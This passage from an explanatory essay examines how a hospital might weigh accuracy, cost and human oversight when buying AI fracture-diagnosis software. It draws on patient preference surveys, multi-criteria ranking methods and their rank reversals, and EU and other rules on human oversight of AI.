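A larger US survey gave a very different impression. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash that an AI diagnoses from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and had to choose one from each. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, which means they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

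An AI as good as a general practitioner (GP) added 19.1 points compared with one that was worse than a GP. One as good as a specialist added 24.8 points, and one better than a specialist added 32.5. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1 points, so a clinician mattered more to people than the regulator did, and performance could matter more than either.

### Why the two surveys disagree

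| | Danish survey | US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Physician responsible for the decision | Clinician present at the visit |
| Worst AI offered | As good as a physician | Worse than a GP |
| Best AI offered | Significantly better than a physician | Better than a specialist |
| Effect of the human role | 46.8% of total weight | +18.4 points |
| Effect of performance | 6.6% of total weight | +32.5 points |

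The swings are a likely explanation. No Danish respondent had to consider an AI that was worse than a doctor, so performance had less scope to affect their choices. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce them, and they expect that including them would have changed the weight of performance.

The US figures allow a rough test. Without the "worse than a GP" level, the difference between performing at a GP's level and performing better than a specialist is 32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for a clinician. Performance therefore has a larger effect than the clinician over the full range, but a smaller one over a range more like the Danish one.

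But the range doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Physician responsibility had about seven times the weight of performance in the Danish survey, while the clinician had about 1.4 times the effect of performance in the shortened US comparison. The surveys use different measures, so these ratios are only roughly comparable. Respondents who had never seen a bad AI might also have chosen differently among the good ones.

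Several other differences could account for the rest. The surveys took place in different countries, and the US one ran from December 2024 to January 2025, several years after the Danish one. Being "responsible" also differs from being "present", since a clinician can be in the room while the software makes the diagnosis. The Danish alternative to a responsible physician was a responsible machine, which many people may find absurd or alarming. The US survey was about a rash, while some of the Danish choices involved severe disease and treatment. To isolate the effect of the range, researchers would have to give the same questions to two randomly assigned groups and change only the worst AI on offer.

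Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found a much smaller gap between the effects of the two features. They showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heart rhythm. A statement that a healthcare provider checks the results raised the chance that patients would use the device by 17.9 points, while high rather than low performance raised it by 14.9. When patients chose which device they trusted more, performance had a slightly larger effect than the statement, at 16.6 points against 15.5. The labels without the statement didn't rule out such a check, so some patients may have assumed there was one.

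The averages hide large differences between people. The statement about a provider added 30.1 points among patients aged 55 or over, but only 13 to 14 among younger ones. It added 25.3 points among people with little or moderate familiarity with AI and 9.6 among those very familiar with it. A hospital that treats mostly elderly people with fractures might therefore find more demand for a doctor than a national survey would suggest.

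### Why a survey can't supply the hospital's weights

If the hospital copies a published result into its table, the choice of result can change which system wins. Suppose the hospital keeps cost at 0.25 and divides the remaining 0.75 between oversight and accuracy. With the Danish proportions, oversight gets 0.66 and B wins. With the US proportions, using the full range of performance, oversight gets 0.27 and A wins.

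Neither calculation is legitimate. The surveys measured how much respondents valued the difference between an ordinary AI and an excellent one, or between a bad one and an excellent one, whereas the hospital's systems differ by 32 errors in 10,000 cases. The surveys also didn't test the effect of price. Bracic and colleagues told respondents that all visits cost the same, and Ploug and colleagues didn't include cost as a feature, so respondents may have wanted a doctor more than they would if they had to pay extra for one.

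The hospital could run its own survey with its own figures, but the method would still affect the answer. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung cancer patients in Belgium and Italy, five-year survival got 59% to 63% of the total weight in the choice experiment and 31% to 33% with swing weighting. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* compared the methods for glucose monitors. The most important feature had 14.9 times the weight of the least important one in the choice experiment, but only 1.4 times with swing weighting.

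In both studies, swing weighting spread the weight more evenly. This may be because people avoid extreme ratings when a facilitator asks for numbers, or because they focus on one or two features when they have to choose quickly. Either way, a panel whose weights come out at 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 should check whether the method evened them out, and a good way to do that is to look at the trade-offs the weights imply.

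### Whose weights should count

Patients have a strong claim to set the weights because they bear the consequences of wrong findings and may want a person to talk to. But they see little of what review costs or how well it works. Doctors know more about both, though their jobs and workload are at stake. Managers pay for the review, which gives them a reason to undervalue benefits that never appear in a budget. In a publicly funded hospital, taxpayers also pay, and most of them will be patients one day.

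Ploug and colleagues argue that policy should take account of the population's preferences because respect for autonomy favours policies that let people protect their own interests, and because elected governments are supposed to represent those interests. They add that ethical, legal and professional concerns also matter, so preferences can't settle policy alone. In their survey, respondents' weights did not differ significantly with how much contact they had with the health service. A survey of the general public may therefore be an acceptable substitute for one of patients, at least in Denmark.

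The Government Analysis Function's guide divides the work differently. Experts supply evidence about how the options perform and shouldn't express preferences in that role, while a separate group sets the weights. This distinction helps the hospital. A radiologist's knowledge of how many errors colleagues catch is evidence and belongs in the accuracy figures, but their view of what answerability is worth is a preference, with no more authority than a patient's. The guide also says it is often appropriate to limit weighting to people with a strategic view of the problem. In a hospital, that would probably mean senior managers and leave out patients.

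Another approach is to collect weights from several groups and keep each group's weights separate. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* describes a project that planned to get weights from five groups of stakeholders in each country. A hospital that did this could see whether disagreement between the groups affects which system it buys. If every group gives oversight less than half of the weight, they all prefer A to B. But an average of 0.45 could also come from patients at 0.60 and managers at 0.30, in which case patients would choose B and managers would choose A. Calculation can't resolve that disagreement, so the hospital's board has to decide whose weights to use, and it should record its decision.

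### Preferences based on a mistake

Many people probably want a doctor to check the AI because they expect the doctor to catch its mistakes. The experiments on joint accuracy showed that reviewers often fail to improve accuracy. Nicholson Price, a co-author of the US survey, warns in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI for each patient.

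The survey couldn't separate this expectation from other reasons for wanting a clinician. Bracic and colleagues varied performance and the clinician's presence independently, but note that the two aren't independent in a real clinic. A respondent who saw an AI "about the same as a general practitioner" with a clinician present could reasonably have assumed that the pair would do better than the AI alone. Part of the 18.4 points may therefore reflect a guess about accuracy. If the hospital weighted oversight by that figure, it would count the guess alongside the measured accuracy, and the guess might be wrong.

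This is a good reason not to let such preferences bind the hospital. Weights should express what people value, but how often doctors catch errors is a factual question the hospital can test. A patient who wants B because it seems safer, and would change their mind on seeing the results, doesn't value review for itself.

Even so, the hospital can't dismiss a preference just because some of the people who hold it are mistaken. Some patients want a doctor who will answer for the finding, and test results don't show that they're wrong to want this. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients who distrust AI may avoid care that uses it. If patients stay away from A's scans, their fractures go undiagnosed whether or not their distrust is justified. The hospital should try to estimate that harm and count it as a result of choosing A, separately from the weight for oversight.

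The hospital could run a better survey by first telling respondents that the system makes about 600 errors in 10,000 cases without a doctor and about 632 with one, then asking which they would choose and how much extra they would pay for it. People who still chose the doctor would show how much they value oversight for reasons other than accuracy. In the label survey, people who knew AI well put much less weight on a provider's check, which suggests information might change some minds. But those people may differ in other ways, and Holm and Ploug found that even respondents who considered themselves knowledgeable wanted a responsible human.

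Medicines regulators face a similar problem. The European Medicines Agency has identified conjoint analysis as a method that could help it weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, according to *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment*. The patient preferences it measures would inform the decision, while trials would provide the evidence about what the drug does.

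### Setting weights by kind of value

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026), a philosophical proposal, sorts criteria into three kinds before weighting them. Intrinsic values, such as dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy, deserve respect for their own sake. Instrumental values, such as accuracy and efficiency, matter for what they achieve. Relational values, such as trust and accountability, concern the relationships between people, institutions and AI systems. The proposal would limit how much the choice of weights can affect the result. Intrinsic values can never have a weight of zero, and an option that violates a minimum standard on one of them should be dropped or reconsidered before anyone adds up scores.

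The paper tries this on two invented diagnostic systems, one more accurate and the other better on privacy and fairness. The second system wins in four of five clinical settings. The exception is emergency medicine, where the more accurate system wins by 3.4 to 3.3. If privacy and fairness have equal weights, the more accurate system wins only when accuracy gets more than about two thirds of the total weight. These results depend on scores and weights that the authors acknowledge making up for illustration.

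The rule against zero weights doesn't protect much, since a weight of 0.001 satisfies it. Excluding options that fail a minimum standard protects more, but it isn't a weighting method. Stakeholders are also asked to discuss the "relative importance" of each criterion, which can lead to the mistake that swing weighting is meant to prevent. The authors accept that there is no neutral rule for choosing the correct weights, so patients and managers could sort the values identically and still disagree about the weights.

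The sorting itself is more useful, because human oversight has benefits in several categories. Catching errors is an instrumental benefit, having an answerable doctor is a relational one, and giving patients a chance to be heard is arguably a matter of dignity. The panel could therefore divide the €14.40 among the benefits that the oversight score covers. If it assigns €6 to giving patients someone who can hear them and change a finding, that is €60,000 per 10,000 cases, and the hospital can ask whether an appeals desk for A would do the same for less.

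## Combining the scores into a ranking

So far the hospital has combined the scores by adding them up after weighting, which gave A 0.55, B 0.45 and C 0.41 (with review of flagged cases scored at 0.5). B comes first under other well-known rules applied to the same table.

Before using any rule, the hospital should check for dominance. One offer dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The hospital can drop a dominated offer, because no set of weights would make it the best choice. None of the three systems dominates another. A is the most accurate and the cheapest, B has the most review, and C is cheaper than B and has more review than A.

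### The weighted sum and its assumptions

The rule the hospital has been using is the weighted sum:

total = (*w*₁ × *v*₁) + (*w*₂ × *v*₂) + (*w*₃ × *v*₃)

Each *w* is a weight and each *v* is a score. A result is easy to trace to individual criteria. For example, A leads B by 0.10 because it gains 0.30 on accuracy and 0.25 on cost but loses 0.45 on oversight.

In *HugSelect*, Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026) used a weighted sum to rank 71,274 AI models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They preferred it to more elaborate methods because users can inspect the result and change their priorities without making a long series of comparisons. Across 44 test scenarios, they found no significant overall difference in ranking quality between their tool and four commercial chatbots. They judged quality by which models published studies had used, which may not have been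 the best ones.

The weighted sum relies on three assumptions. The first is that every score is on an interval scale. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* recommends ordinal scores for ethical criteria and then adds them up. In its emergency-medicine example, the more accurate system wins 3.4 to 3.3, which implies a weight of 0.7 for accuracy. Raising the other system's accuracy score from 3 to 3.2 would not change their order on accuracy, but the other system would then win 3.44 to 3.4.

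Even with good interval scores, the hospital can meaningfully compare only the differences between totals, not their ratios. A zero marks the worst offer rather than no value, so totals of 0.55 for A and 0.41 for C don't show that A is a third better.

The second assumption is that people can value the criteria separately. Under the strict definition in the Government Analysis Function's guide, the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. A panel member breaks this assumption if they would pay more for review when the model is less accurate.

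Some methods allow for such interactions. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) found that some criteria in a published ranking of countries' AI development were redundant. It recalculated the ranking with the Choquet integral, a formula that can give overlapping criteria less combined credit than they would get separately. The hospital doesn't need this formula because its oversight score already excludes the errors that doctors catch.

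The third assumption is full compensation, which means that a good enough result on one criterion can make up for any result on another. With the hospital's weights, 48 fewer errors in 10,000 cases make up for having no doctor at all. A panel member who wouldn't accept that trade for any reduction in errors is objecting to the method, so different weights won't satisfy them. The Axiology–MCDA paper acknowledges that a weighted sum may mislead when values have no common measure, and suggests that outranking methods may suit such cases better.

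### PROMETHEE

Outranking methods compare the options in pairs and measure how strong the case is for preferring one to the other. Jean-Pierre Brans introduced one of the best known, PROMETHEE (Preference Ranking Organization Method for Enrichment of Evaluations), in 1982.

For each pair of options and each criterion, the user turns the difference into a preference between 0 and 1. The user chooses how. Any difference at all can count as 1, or differences below a threshold can count as 0, or the preference can rise gradually with the difference. The support for option *a* over option *b* is then

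*π*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *wⱼ* × *Pⱼ*(*a*, *b*)

where *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j* and *Pⱼ* is the preference for *a* on that criterion, which is 0 if *a* is the worse of the two.

Each option's positive score is its average support over the other options, and its negative score is their average support over it. The net score is the positive score minus the negative one. PROMETHEE II ranks options by net score. PROMETHEE I, a more cautious version, ranks one option above another only if neither its positive nor its negative score is worse, and otherwise treats them as incomparable.

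Suppose the hospital keeps its weights, ignores accuracy gaps under 0.5 percentage points, and counts any difference on cost or oversight in full. The largest accuracy gap is 0.32 points, so accuracy no longer affects the ranking.

| Pair | Support for the first | Support for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 (cost) | 0.45 (oversight) |
| A and C | 0.25 (cost) | 0.45 (oversight) |
| B and C | 0.45 (oversight) | 0.25 (cost) |

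B's positive score is 0.45 and its negative score is 0.25, so its net score is +0.2. C has 0.35 for both, so its net score is 0. A has 0.25 and 0.45, so its net score is −0.2. PROMETHEE therefore ranks A last, although the weighted sum ranked it first. B has the highest positive score and the lowest negative score, so the cautious version also ranks it first.

The threshold causes this reversal. If the hospital counted even small differences in accuracy, the net scores would be +0.10 for A, +0.05 for B and −0.15 for C, the same order as in the weighted sum.

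A test on 1,000 images can't reliably detect a gap of 0.32 points, but that doesn't justify the threshold, which treats the gap as zero. If the best estimate is that B makes 32 more errors than A in 10,000 cases, the hospital should expect about 32 more, even though the true number could be higher or lower. The panel has also valued those 32 errors at €96,000, so ignoring them would be inconsistent.

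The weights mean different things in the two methods. In the weighted sum, the 0.30 weight on accuracy is the value of raising accuracy from 93.68% to 94%. In PROMETHEE, it is how much accuracy counts when two systems are compared, provided the gap between them is large enough. A hospital that wants to use PROMETHEE should therefore ask its panel for weights again. With the 0.5-point threshold, the weight on accuracy has no effect, and B wins whenever oversight has more weight than cost.

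PROMETHEE's main advantage here is that it can use an order without numerical scores. The hospital only had to say that full review is better than flagged review, and flagged review better than none. Changing the score for flagged review from 0.5 to 0.9 moved C from last place to first in the weighted sum, but it doesn't affect the PROMETHEE ranking.

But using only the order of the systems on each criterion also loses information. The step from no review to flagged review counts as much as the step from no review to full review, and the €2 between A and C counts as much as the €8 between A and B. The hospital knows the size of the cost differences, so for cost it can use a preference that grows with the difference. If this preference rises linearly from 0 to 1 at a difference of €8, the net scores become +0.23 for B, +0.06 for C and −0.29 for A.

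Another limit, according to the Government Analysis Function's guide, is that outranking methods produce only a ranking, not an amount of benefit to compare with a cost. The hospital can't tell from B's +0.2 whether B is worth an extra €80,000 for every 10,000 cases.

### The veto in ELECTRE

ELECTRE, a family of outranking methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, limits how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. In its basic form, option *a* outranks option *b* if the criteria on which *a* is at least as good as *b* have enough of the total weight, and *b* is not better than *a* on any criterion by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

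Suppose the hospital requires more than half of the weight for one system to outrank another, and counts every difference in accuracy. A outranks B because it is better on accuracy and cost, which together have 0.55 of the weight. Now suppose the hospital adds a veto, under which a system with no review can't outrank one in which a doctor decides every case. A no longer outranks B. B doesn't outrank A either, because it is better only on oversight, which has 0.45 of the weight, so the two are incomparable under this method.

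That may frustrate a hospital that has to buy something, but it accurately describes a panel that thinks A is better on most counts and won't accept what A lacks. The veto stops the hospital from ranking A above B just because A is slightly more accurate and costs less, but it doesn't remove A from the list. Someone still has to decide where the veto applies. If it also covered the gap between no review and flagged review, A couldn't outrank C either.

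### Distances, regrets and degrees of belief

TOPSIS ranks options by their distance from two imaginary options, an ideal one with the best result on every criterion and an anti-ideal one with the worst. With the hospital's scores and weights, B falls short of the ideal by 0.30 on accuracy and 0.25 on cost, and A falls short by 0.45 on oversight. B's total shortfall is larger, but TOPSIS normally uses straight-line distance, which is 0.39 for B and 0.45 for A, so B is closer to the ideal. B ranks first with a final score of 0.54, followed by A with 0.46 and C with 0.44.

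*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) explains that users of TOPSIS can choose among several ways to define the ideal, measure distance and put the criteria on a common scale. A common alternative to scoring from 0 to 1 is to divide each figure by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column. The three accuracies are then almost equal, and the scores become 0.74 for B, 0.53 for C and 0.26 for A. This choice of scale, which few members of the panel would notice, swaps A and C in the ranking.

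VIKOR balances a small total shortfall against a small worst shortfall on any one criterion. A has the smallest total, 0.45, but all of it is on oversight. B's total is 0.55, but its worst shortfall is only 0.30. If the hospital weights the total and the worst shortfall equally, B ranks first, and A and C tie. With only three options, though, VIKOR requires a bigger lead than B's for a single winner, so it returns all three as acceptable compromises.

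The evidential reasoning approach lets assessors spread their belief over several grades. An assessor might be 60% confident that B's review is good and 30% confident that it is adequate, and leave the other 10% unassigned because the vendor's records are incomplete. If "good" is worth 1, "adequate" 0.5 and "poor" 0, B's oversight score lies between 0.75 and 0.85. The method combines such assessments across criteria using a rule from the mathematical theory of evidence, and shows how much the result depends on missing information. This is useful when a vendor's records are patchy, but the panel still has to decide what each grade is worth.

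### A fourth offer that changes the winner

Suppose a fourth vendor offers system D, which is 84% accurate, costs €8 a case and has no human review. A is more accurate than D, costs half as much and also has no human review, so nobody should buy D. Adding it to the table shouldn't affect the choice among the others.

If the hospital rescales accuracy to run from 84% to 94% and leaves the weights alone, this happens:

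| System | Accuracy (0.30) | Cost (0.25) | Oversight (0.45) | Total | Total before D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.968 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.968 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | |

B now ranks first and A drops to third. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. Before D was added, B and C had the worst accuracy and scored 0 for it. Now they score almost as well as A on accuracy, because all three are far more accurate than D.

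The weight of 0.30, worth €96,000, used to cover a swing of 32 errors in 10,000 cases and now covers a swing of 1,000. This cuts the value of avoiding one error from €3,000 to €96, though nobody on the panel decided to change it.

One remedy is to set new weights whenever the range changes. At €3,000 per error, the larger swing is worth €3 million, which gives weights of 0.930 for accuracy, 0.025 for cost and 0.045 for oversight. A then scores 0.955, B 0.945 and C 0.942, which restores the original order.

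The other is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the offers. The Government Analysis Function's guide calls this a global scale, as opposed to a local scale, whose ends depend on the offers. The guide also allows scores below zero for options outside the range. If the hospital had kept its accuracy scale at 93.68% to 94%, D would have scored about −30 on it, and the other three totals would have stayed the same.

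Dropping dominated offers first would also have removed D, but this doesn't always work. If D cost €3, it would be the cheapest offer, so A would no longer dominate it. B would still win on the rescaled table with the old weights. The vendor of B could therefore benefit from a weak rival bid, and a hospital that rescales its criteria after the bids come in gives vendors a reason to arrange one.

Rank reversal can also happen with PROMETHEE. With the original D in the comparison and the same settings as before, the net scores are +0.33 for C, +0.30 for B, +0.05 for A and −0.68 for D. C now ranks above B, even though B still beats C by 0.45 to 0.25 when the hospital compares only those two. C gains more from D's presence because it beats D on all three criteria, while B loses to D on cost. Fixing the ends of the scales can't prevent this, because each net score is an average over the other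 offers on the list. The hospital can guard against it by removing dominated offers and checking the pairwise results as well as the net scores.

### How often the methods agree

The choice of ranking method may matter less than it appears from the hospital's figures. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) applied ten ranking methods, including the weighted sum, PROMETHEE II, TOPSIS and VIKOR, to three decisions about which tool to use to explain a model's outputs.

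In the first, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated three tools on how well they explained a model that detects hateful images. All ten methods ranked the tools in the same order. In the second, on explaining diabetes predictions, nine of the ten methods agreed on the winner. The third compared four tools for explaining credit decisions on 23 criteria. SHAP got 29 of a possible 30 points when the ten rankings were pooled, meaning it came first in nine and second in one.

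This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent methods would be, because several of the ten are closely related to the weighted sum. The study also didn't include human oversight as a criterion. But its third case shows that methods can agree closely on a result that is still sensitive to the weights. Across 200 rankings recalculated with different weights, SHAP came first in only 15% and another tool, LIME, in 81.5%. VIKOR alone produced three different winners.

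The paper concludes that LIME is the more robust choice, but its test doesn't support that well. According to its formula, the test added the same amount, from −0.40 to +0.40, to every weight and then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. With 23 criteria, the average weight is about 0.04, so adding 0.40 to each makes them nearly equal, and subtracting 0.40 does much the same after rescaling. Most of the 200 rankings therefore show which tool ranks first when every criterion counts about the same. That is useful, but it gives a user with good reasons for unequal weights no reason to switch to LIME.

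### Picking the method to get the winner

Anyone who knows these methods could object that a ranking proves very little. The hospital's scores and weights are the same in every row below.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | B | C |
| PROMETHEE, counting any accuracy gap | A | B | C |
| PROMETHEE, ignoring gaps under 0.5 points | B | C | A |
| TOPSIS, scores from 0 to 1 | B | A | C |
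| TOPSIS, figures divided by the root of their summed squares | B | C | A |
| VIKOR | B | A and C tie | |

A manager who wants system A can justify it with a weighted sum, and one who wants system B can justify it with any of several textbook methods. Either could say the result came from a recognised technique, and most colleagues wouldn't know that another technique gives a different answer.

Suitability for the decision is a better reason to choose a method than popularity. *Popularity of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (Danielson, 2023) ranks the best-known methods by how visible and widely used they are, not by their theoretical performance, so a high rank doesn't show that a method gives good answers. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (2018) classifies 56 methods by the features of the problem they can handle. A buyer can use it to rule out unsuitable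 methods, but this can still leave several that give different rankings.

The weighted sum suits this hospital best if the panel has set its weights by comparing swings, because it keeps the trade-offs the panel accepted. Under them, A is worth €32,000 more than B per 10,000 cases, and TOPSIS and VIKOR can rank B above A only by departing from those trade-offs. If the panel can rank the levels of review but can't agree on how far apart they are, PROMETHEE makes better use of what the panel knows.

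The main protection is to fix the method in advance. The Government Analysis Function's guide recommends a written plan of the techniques, supported by the person commissioning the analysis and an independent reviewer. The hospital's plan should also cover the ends of each scale, any thresholds or vetoes, and how to treat ties. These details can change the ranking, as the 0.5-point threshold did when it moved A from first place to last.

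The hospital should agree on the plan before it opens the bids. Someone who has already seen the three offers can work out which method favours the system they prefer and argue for that method on apparently neutral grounds. People may already know roughly what each vendor sells, so agreeing early can't rule out manipulation completely, but it does force them to defend the method before they can be sure of the result.

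A public body may have less freedom to choose. UK government policy on public spending allows multi-criteria scoring only to narrow a long list of options. The body must then assess the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

### How far the inputs can move

The hospital should also report a sensitivity analysis showing how much each input would have to change before another system ranked first. The guide suggests changing one input at a time to see which has the most effect, then changing several together.

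For the weighted sum, with the scale ends and the value of everything else held fixed, the results are:

| Input | Value used | A loses first place if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Value of full review, per case | €14.40 | above €17.60 |
| Value of an avoided error | €3,000 | below €2,000 |
| Price of B, per case | €12 | below €8.80 |
| Score for flagged review | 0.5 | above 0.81 |
| Share of model errors that B's doctors catch | 50% | above 51.2% |
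| Share of correct outputs that B's doctors wrongly override | 2% | below 1.88% |

The last two rows are the most worrying. The panel may spend days debating the value of human review, but A would still win if that value rose by €3. If B's doctors catch 51.2% of errors instead of 50%, however, B makes about 11 fewer errors in 10,000 cases, which is enough to bring its score level with A's.

A trial with 400 model errors leaves a margin of error of about five points on the catch rate, and narrowing it to 1.2 points would take more than 6,000 errors. The hospital therefore can't conclude that A is better than B, only that A is slightly ahead on its best estimates. A longer trial would help more than further discussion of the weights, but eventually it would cost more than choosing correctly between two such close systems is worth.

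The hospital can change all the weights at once using Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA), which draws many random sets of weights and counts how often each option comes first. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* used SMAA because the right weights for its country ranking were unknown. If flagged review scores 0.5, A comes first with 72% of all possible sets of weights, B with 23% and C with 4%. If it scores 0.9, the shares are 63% for A, 8% for B and 29% for C.

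A's 72% is the share of weight sets that rank A first, not the probability that A is the right choice. It includes sets that give oversight almost no weight, and there may be nobody on the panel who supports those. The hospital can instead draw only from weights that someone is willing to defend. If managers would give oversight a weight of 0.30 and patients would give it 0.60, and the draws stay between those limits, A wins with 64% of the sets, B with 22% and C with 13%. All of these shares are based on fixed performance figures, so they don't reflect the doubt about how many errors B's doctors catch.

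## Treating human oversight as a minimum requirement

Most of these ranking rules let high accuracy or a low price make up for having no doctor at all. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can make oversight a minimum requirement. It then drops the offers that don't meet it and compares the rest on accuracy and cost.

Machine-learning engineers often choose models this way. Er's guide for AI Singapore, *What are some internal and external considerations when selecting evaluation metrics?*, calls the figure a team tries to maximise the "optimising metric" and figures that only have to be good enough, such as running time or memory use, "satisficing metrics". If a phone app must answer within 100 milliseconds, models that take 90 and 99 milliseconds both pass, and the faster one gets no extra credit. The team then picks the most accurate model that passes.

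Er also describes the alternative of combining accuracy and running time in a formula, such as accuracy − 0.5 × running time. The formula needs an exchange rate, here 0.5. A threshold doesn't, which makes it attractive for oversight, where people find it so hard to agree on a rate. But an oversight threshold is written in words that people can interpret differently, so it is harder to check than whether a model takes under 100 milliseconds.

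### How the wording picks the winner

The hospital could write its requirement in several ways, all of which sound reasonable.

| Requirement | Offers that pass | Best of those on accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can halt the system at any time | A, B, C | A |
| A doctor rereads any image whose finding the patient contests | A, B, C, if the hospital sets up an appeals desk | A |
| A doctor decides at least the most uncertain fifth of cases | B, C | C |
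| A doctor decides every case | B | B |

If a doctor must decide at least the uncertain cases, the requirement rules out A. C is as accurate as B, at 93.68%, and costs half as much, so the hospital can choose C without weighting the criteria. If a doctor must decide every case, only B is left, and its vendor has little reason to lower the price if it knows that no rival can meet the requirement.

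The wording of the requirement matters too. If the hospital required a doctor to decide "every case the model flags", A would pass because its model flags nothing, and C's vendor could set its software to flag fewer cases and still comply. Fixing the doctor's share of cases at a fifth closes both loopholes.

The hospital should publish the requirement before vendors bid, because some can adapt to it. If A's software could flag its most uncertain fifth of cases for doctors, their joint accuracy could reach 95.16%. At €8 per review, A would cost about €5.60 a case. It would then be more accurate and cheaper than C, but the hospital won't see that offer if A's vendor learns of the requirement only when its bid fails.

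Under a minimum requirement, a system also gets no advantage from having more oversight than the minimum. B's doctors decide 800 more cases in every 1,000 than C's, but this doesn't favor B under a requirement that C also meets.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The law sets some of these requirements. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system safely.

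Nothing in that list requires a person to approve each output, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

So Article 14 doesn't automatically exclude A. The hospital could give a trained doctor the power to reverse any of A's findings and halt the software, and argue that this is enough. That argument might fail, because the measures must match the system's risks and autonomy. The EDPS expects more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

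Under Article 26, buyers must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains. They must also support those people, monitor the system and suspend it if it seems dangerous. For example, a doctor can use the vendor's override button only if the hospital gives them the time and authority to do so.

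These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The hospital's software is probably in the second group, because software that reads medical images is usually a medical device. If a system is already in use on the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone changes its design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

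Under the same regulation, organisations must still support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to guarantee a particular level. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14, can be limited for those products. A hospital signing a five-year contract now doesn't know exactly which duties will apply by the end of it, but it can still write the abilities listed in Article 14 into the contract.

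Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional testing methods don't easily fit a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't so easily establish that a doctor "remains aware" of automation bias. The Act lists what overseers must be able to do and requires member states to set penalties, so McClune (2026) overstates the problem in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* by complaining that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. But the Act sets no maximum workload and no share of errors that a reviewer has to catch.

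### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a human in the loop. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which in practice require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

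Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and regulators don't accept that a person clicking "approve" is enough to take a decision outside it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The guidance expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant information. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes similar guidance from July 2025, under which reviewers must look beyond the algorithm's inputs. British law now defines a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it.

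Placing a person at the end of the process may not be enough either. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Organisations often misjudge how much human oversight their decisions receive. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, the office concluded that many were likely making solely automated decisions without realising it.

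Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the person isn't really deciding. This is a poor test of a reviewer when the system is accurate. B's doctors change about 6% of findings. A perfect reviewer of a 99% accurate model would change only 1%, and could score worse on this test than a careless reviewer who overrode outputs at random. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them is a better way to tell the two apart.

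For the hospital, A's findings are solely automated, and so are the 800 in every 1,000 that C issues without a doctor. B's might be too if its doctors had ten seconds per case and couldn't correct anything. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the hospital uses the findings. If the treating physician examines the patient and weighs the software's finding against other evidence, a person has made the decision about treatment. If the hospital sends the patient home because of a finding of "no fracture", it's much less clear that a person has decided. C could meet the hospital's own requirement and still be legally doubtful for four patients in five, so the hospital needs legal advice before it writes the tender.

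### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government makes the human role depend on the stakes. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these requirements for its departments:

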